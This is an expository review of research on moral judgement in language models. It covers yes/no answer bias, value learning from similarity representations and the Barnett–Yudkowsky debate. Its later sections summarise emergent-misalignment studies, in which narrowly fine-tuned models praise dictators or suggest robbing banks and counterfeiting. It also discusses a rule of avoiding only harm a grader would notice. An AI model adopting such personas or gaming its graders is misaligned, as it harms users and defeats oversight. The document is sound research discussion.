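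In this test "no" always means inaction, so the results also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". Cheung and colleagues had reported such a habit as a separate bias. According to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" versions of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated the causes of this habit with 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. For each dilemma, the study measured how much more often a model endorsed an option when "yes" was the answer in its favour than when "no" was. Call this contrast d₁ when "yes" comes first in the printed list of answers, and d₂ when "no" comes first. Then

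$$\text{effect of the word} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the position} = \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, on a scale where −1 means that the model always answers "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so d₂ must have been −0.49. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model had no clear preference for approving or rejecting, so its bias came from the form of the answer, not a moral view. GPT-5.6 Luna's contrast was close to zero, but with neutral letters it clearly preferred to approve, whatever the question.

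Huang also let the models answer in their own words, and had other models classify the answers. These classifications agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable positions that didn't show in their answers to yes-or-no questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements are unreliable. Some reported differences between people and models may therefore be due to the test format rather than to the models' lack of moral understanding.

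### What children grasp early and late

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* notes that even young children distinguish right from wrong in ways that depend on context. In 1981 Judith Smetana showed that preschoolers thought hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that sitting in the wrong place at story time would be fine if there were no rule about it. It is less certain whether moral evaluation starts in infancy. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had pushed it down. A later replication in 37 laboratories found no such preference.

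Jean Piaget told children about a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups and another who broke one cup while trying to sneak some jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier. Between about four and eight, children increasingly judge people by what they meant to do.

Learning to act on a moral rule can take years longer than learning to state it. In experiments that Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris published in 2013, children aged three to eight all said that they themselves should share stickers equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves.

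Models seem to make Smetana's distinction too. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, most companies' models rated the severity of breaches of mere social norms at about zero, lower than the human average. But none of the studies described here tracked the order in which models learn moral distinctions during training, so they can't be used to compare which distinctions models and children find hard to learn.

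None of them matched children and models on moral experience, either. A child who hits a sibling sees the tears and hears what a parent says about it. A language model reads advice columns, court reports, philosophy and perhaps the test questions. Researchers could get closer by training small models on speech to children, as some BabyLM entrants do, and testing at intervals whether the models treat hitting differently from sitting in the wrong place.

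### Fifty actions and a fixed map

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied the learning of values directly. They imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid other actions that the owner would consider similar, without having to try each of them first. Whether it does so depends on which actions seem similar to the robot. Their main experiment had four steps:

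1. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Twenty people scored each action from 0 (very immoral) to 100 (very virtuous).
2. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and 20 language models supplied similarities of their own. The rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's measured its representational alignment, much as in the work on everyday objects.
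3. A simple learner received one model's similarities and could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, it had to choose one of ten actions, which came at random from a set of 25. It then received a reward close to that action's human score. Any choice with a score below 50 counted as harmful.
4. The learner then chose among the other 25 actions, without any further learning.

A small case shows why the similarities matter. Suppose the learner knows the scores y₀ and y₁ of two actions and has to predict the score of a new one. If the new action is equally similar to both, the prediction is

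$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_0+y_1)}{s+k}$$

where c is the new action's similarity to each known action, k is the similarity between the two known actions, and s is an action's similarity to itself. Take a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral. The learner has stolen a quarter and refused to pay a taxi driver, and each scored −2. Let s be 1 and k be 0.5. The new action is leaving a restaurant without paying. A learner that sees the resemblance, with c = 0.6, predicts 0.6 × (−4)/1.5 = −1.6. One that sees little resemblance, with c = 0.1, predicts −0.27, so the action looks almost neutral.

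The second learner is also less certain. Wynn and colleagues' learners choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random value for each action from the range the learner considers plausible, then taking the action with the highest draw. For the type of learner this formula describes, the variance of that range is s − 2c²/(s + k). This makes it possible to work out how often leaving without paying would look better than an action the learner knows to be neutral:

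| Similarity c | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of looking better than neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.72 | 1% |
| 0.1 | −0.27 | 0.99 | 39% |

Values are slower and riskier to learn with an unfamiliar representation, because each penalty teaches the learner little about other actions and the learner finds out that an action is harmful by doing it. A learner can also generalize too far. If it thought wearing a scary costume resembled theft, for example, it would avoid something fun and harmless.

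Misjudging how the new action relates to the known ones (c) changes the formula's prediction more than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other (k). Lowering c by 0.5 changes the prediction by 1.33, while lowering k by 0.5 changes it by 0.8.

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory in simulations with invented moral scores. Learners with better-aligned similarities made far fewer harmful choices, with rank correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 between alignment and harmful choices. But the perfect similarities came from the moral scores, so they already contained the information the learners were meant to learn.

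The results with real human scores were more mixed. Better-aligned learners made clearly fewer harmful choices on the 25 new actions (−0.69), but slightly more while learning (+0.14), although their average reward was higher. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners chose actions just below the cutoff of 50 more often, but chose very bad ones far less often. That would be safer, but the number of harmful choices alone doesn't show that human-like representations made learning morality safer. The researchers also tested nine other kinds of score, such as honesty and fairness. Better-aligned learners made fewer bad choices while learning six of these, but slightly more for compassion, integrity and loyalty.

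A control experiment compared people's judgements of how similar actions are with similarities based only on the length of each action's description. When learning morality, the learner made 38 harmful choices in 1,000 steps with people's judgements, and then 18 among new actions. With the length-based similarities, it made 594 and 438. When the reward depended on length instead of morality, the length-based similarities worked better during learning. Human-like representations therefore help with learning human values in particular, rather than with learning in general.

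The figure of 594 also shows how artificial the setting is. A learner that remembered what had happened would try each of the 25 actions about once, and should make a few dozen harmful choices at most. This learner couldn't do that because its similarities were fixed, whereas a real network can change its representations as it learns. The comparison on new actions is more informative, because a learner can't rely on memory for actions it hasn't seen. The 20 language models had alignments with people between 0.06 and 0.40, so none was very close. The human scores were also averages from English-speaking Americans, who may disagree with one another and with people elsewhere.

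Wynn and colleagues also gave the task to nine chat models, with earlier actions and rewards in the prompt. Most made less than one harmful choice on average, and the worst made about three. The models had presumably learned most of the relevant values already, so the task was too easy to show much about how they learn.

The main experiment tests whether a learner can predict scores and extend them to new cases. It doesn't test whether the learner is guided by them, because the researchers built the learner to try to do whatever it predicts people will approve of.

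### Knowing values and caring about them

Nobody knows how to reliably build this link into an advanced AI system. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had warned for years that human values are complex and that leaving out any part of them could be disastrous. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. The machine can throw her out, because the person didn't specify that she should survive unhurt.

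*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models are evidence against part of this warning. In Barnett's account, MIRI saw two hard problems: specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and making an AI system pursue what the function recommends. Barnett argues that GPT-4 answers ethical questions sensibly, so a later model could serve as the function. Barnett thinks ordinary human judgement is a high enough standard because the person in the story wanted an ordinary thing. Barnett concludes that specifying values is easier than MIRI suggested, and that its researchers should be more optimistic. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

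Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of values matters because engineers have to get them into a system's preferences, which is much harder than getting them into its predictions. If the method for shaping preferences is unreliable, a complex target leaves more room for error than a simple one. An earlier MIRI paper that Barnett quotes uses contraception to illustrate the difference between understanding a goal and wanting it. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them want to reproduce every time they have sex.

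Another critic said that a very short program could also tell a system to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a language model, unlike a person on the phone, can be part of the system, with the same information as the rest of it and working at the same speed.

One participant said the important factor is a goal's complexity relative to what the system already knows about the world. This supports Barnett, because a system that already has a compact concept of harm may need few examples to learn to avoid it. But a system that understands people well also has a compact concept of what a grader would notice, so the rival rule of avoiding only harm that a grader would notice becomes easy to learn too. Good moral knowledge therefore makes the intended goal easier to learn than it was before, but not easier than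 its rivals.

Some of Barnett's defenders asked how critics could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences rather than sharing them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises naturally, as it might in a person. Barnett concedes that this wouldn't guarantee success with systems smarter than people. One commenter who shares MIRI's concerns was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but worried that this caring might not be robust. For example, it might not survive in a much more capable system, or it might turn into a desire for approval.

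Yudkowsky also doubts that ordinary morality is the right thing to give an AI. He would prefer goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, which he says aren't part of everyday human life. Others replied that people do write about these goals, so models can learn the concepts from text.

Barnett is right that GPT-4's answers are evidence about the specification problem, since a model that gives sensible moral advice already has much of what the wish-granting machine lacked. But the later experiments on wording point to a problem with using a model's answers as a value function. A system that searches millions of plans for the one the model rates highest may find a plan that scores well because of how its description is worded. Huang's results suggest that asking for free-text answers would reduce this problem, although nobody in that study searched for descriptions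 that fool the model.

Barnett's critics at MIRI are right that the tests of moral verdicts don't measure what guides a system's actions. Smith, Blake and Harris measured this in children by comparing what each child said about sharing with what the child did with real stickers. In a similar experiment on a model, researchers would first ask it whether it should take a forbidden shortcut, then give it a task where the shortcut earns a higher reward and the model has no reason to think anyone is checking.

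## Narrow and general bad behaviour in fine-tuned models

Researchers can also study what guides a model's behaviour by training it to do one bad thing and seeing what else changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the security holes. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

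### The original experiment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises how Betley and colleagues measured the effect. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight after seeing which gave interesting results. The 6 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of how common misaligned answers were.

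Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Misalignment was also largely absent when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security course. So what the models learned seemed to depend on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself.

Other kinds of bad answer can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, while the matching correct ones didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

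### Why the general rule can be easier to learn

Every example in a dataset of bad medical advice fits both the narrow rule "give bad medical advice" and the general rule "be bad", so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. People and small networks tend to learn simple rules first, and the general rule is simpler because it doesn't specify a topic.

A small calculation shows how the general rule could win. Suppose fine-tuning can change two quantities. Raising *a* makes all answers worse, and raising *b* makes only medical answers worse. The badness of a medical answer is a + sb, where s is small if the model has no ready-made representation of specifically medical badness. Training has to raise this sum to a target t. Many combinations would do, but ordinary training that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest overall change:

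$$a = \frac{t}{1+s^2}, \qquad b = \frac{st}{1+s^2}$$

Answers on other topics have a badness of a. If s is 1, half of the badness spreads to them, and if s is 0.5, 80 percent does. A purely narrow solution (a = 0) is possible, but when s is 0.5 it requires an overall change 2.2 times as large as the one that spreads 80 percent of the badness.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the two solutions in real models in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training objective. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the general form of such a penalty:

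$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets its weight. The penalty has to apply to behaviour on other topics to keep the lesson narrow. In the calculation above, when s is 0.5, the share of badness that spreads falls from 80 to about 4 percent if we add a penalty of 99a².

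*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution reduces the training error a lot for a small change to the weights, and a stable one still works after slight disturbances to the weights. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently had a lower error on the narrow data. On this evidence, models can learn the narrow rule, but less easily than the general one.

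Zhang and colleagues looked for an easier way to reach the narrow solution. They trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for changing the size of the training steps. They hoped to find a run that learned the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on other topics. The largest such advantage was about two points out of 100 on their 320 questions about harmful topics. In most of their experiments, a lower training error came with more misalignment on other topics. This fits Soligo and colleagues' result, but none of the schedules rewarded the model for keeping its other behaviour unchanged, so they were unlikely to lead to a different solution.

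Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. Where broad misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned that much of the task after 8 of 40 steps. If the general rule were simply faster to learn, the misalignment should have appeared at the same time as the coding behaviour.

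One possible explanation is that a model's tendency to give bad answers grows from the start of training but has to pass a threshold before it changes what the model writes. Nadaf looked for such early changes in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The first training step on insecure code made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to harmless ones. A step on ordinary chat did the same, and its effect was slightly larger on a comparable scale, so the early shift is mostly not specific to bad data. Models may arrive at the general solution after long training rather than learn it first.

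### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad answers, then tested which ones controlled misalignment. They named the strongest one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made them behave better.

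Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then strengthens a bad character, because such a character would give that advice, and the model starts to show the character's other habits too.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning by giving the model the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so the difference in the model's internal activity came from that description. The differences from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict.

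When Nadaf blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. These results are strong evidence that the pattern contributes to misalignment. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have removed the ability to play any bad character. The experiment also started from a model already trained as a chatbot, so it doesn't show that the pattern came from pretraining.

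*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### A concept of bad character or a pattern in text

On one reading, these results show that models have a compact and roughly human concept of bad character. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably untrustworthy about money too, and the model generalises accordingly. Nadaf describes this as an inference about who wrote the examples. If the examples are independent, n of them change the odds that the writer is malicious rather than careless as follows:

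$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{example}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}\mid\text{careless})}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the odds that a writer is malicious rather than careless start at one to a million, and a malicious writer is twice as likely as a careless one to produce each example. After 20 examples the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one. If the request asks for insecure code for a course, a well-meaning teacher would write the same code, so the examples are weak evidence of the writer's character. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control experiment.

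The control gave a less clear result in Nadaf's smaller model, where insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5 to 8 percent. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better support, because training on answers written in an evil character caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice. But such answers display bad character openly, so it is less surprising that a model picks it up.

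The effect may instead reflect how bad acts appear together in text. Villains in stories lie, steal and threaten people, so a model that has learned to predict their speech will produce these behaviours together, even if it doesn't represent what makes them wrong. Several of the other features that Wang and colleagues found respond to sarcasm and satire, and adding the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, so the model seems to be using a stock character more than a considered idea of wrongdoing.

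The two readings overlap, because people also learn what bad characters are like partly from which acts go together. But if the model has a concept like ours, how far bad behaviour spreads should depend on moral similarity. If it has learned textual patterns instead, form and context should matter more than they do to people.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers in one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. This may be partly because some tasks leave little room for harm; for example, a summary of a mathematics passage is unlikely to endanger anyone.

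Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language in which each task had two equally valid kinds of answer. In one task, the answer could be the last step in a sequence or the first. They trained a small model to give one kind of answer in every subject, then fine-tuned it to give the other in a single subject. The model began to give the new kind of answer in other subjects too, although nothing in the language was good or bad. Broad generalisation from narrow training is therefore not enough to show that a model has a moral concept.

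Form also matters a great deal in natural language. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Both changes reduced misalignment, by 52.5 percent on average. People would normally judge dangerous advice the same way whether it came in a sentence or a line of code.

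Li and colleagues then measured how close the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, answers to the closer prompts tended to be more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for bad answers. For the fourth, insecure code, they weren't, so open-endedness alone couldn't explain the result. When the researchers instead told models to play an evil character, distance made no difference to how evil the answers were, so fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to such a character.

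Soligo and colleagues had earlier found one direction in a model's activity that controlled misalignment in several fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues confirmed that training on medical and on financial advice produced similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04), and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Nadaf's shared pattern did include code, but it was found before fine-tuning, from descriptions of the speaker, while Li and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changed. A model can have a general representation of a reckless speaker even if some kinds of bad data act at least partly in other ways.

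### What a person might learn from the same examples

A person who learned to write insecure code for an employer would probably not start recommending bank robbery. People usually keep what a job requires separate from how they behave elsewhere. But when someone else behaves badly in one area, they may draw broad conclusions about that person. For example, most would hesitate to take financial advice from a doctor who deliberately misled patients. Emergent misalignment resembles this kind of judgement, except that the model then acts like the person it has inferred.

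People's bad behaviour is less consistent than such judgements suggest. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another. A model that generalises from one kind of bad act to all the others may therefore be closer to people's idea of a bad character than to how people behave.

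There appears to be no published experiment in which people learn the narrow examples and then answer unrelated questions. The result would also be hard to interpret. Volunteers who had learned that harmful answers to medical questions earn points might give harmful answers about cars too, because they assumed the same scoring applied. They would look misaligned even though their values hadn't changed. A model's answers could reflect a similar guess about what training rewards, and researchers can't easily distinguish this from a change of character with the usual tests.

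### How well the effect holds up

The effect is much less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a broader benchmark. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

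$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. A model that goes from 60 to 77 percent deceptive answers has used up 0.17 of the remaining 0.40, so its Δ is 0.425. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size showed no clear relation to susceptibility in this group, which had no model above 70 billion weights. Qwen3.8-27B's result may partly reflect the training method, which left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

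Some of the measured misalignment may be lost ability, since a less competent model can give wrong answers that look like deception. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But lost ability can't explain all of the misalignment, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and was only moderately misaligned, while Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points and was the second most susceptible. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so fine-tuning in general doesn't cause the effect.

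The measured rates also depend on which questions researchers ask and how they score the answers. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that the rates changed substantially when they scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The scores from Li and colleagues' judge model had a correlation of only 0.60 with a human's scores. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, yet they had become more discriminatory on the larger test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

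These differences suggest that models don't learn the same general rule, "be bad", from every narrow dataset. One model may become more deceptive and another more abusive, even if both behave badly equally often. There is still strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread beyond the subject of the training data, and Soligo and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that a general solution can be easier to learn than a narrow one. But the general solution may be a cluster of related habits that depend on the model and the data.

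How easily the effect can be reversed is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers in almost any subject and task restored good behaviour broadly. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent speed of the recovery came largely from a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, further training could again move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.
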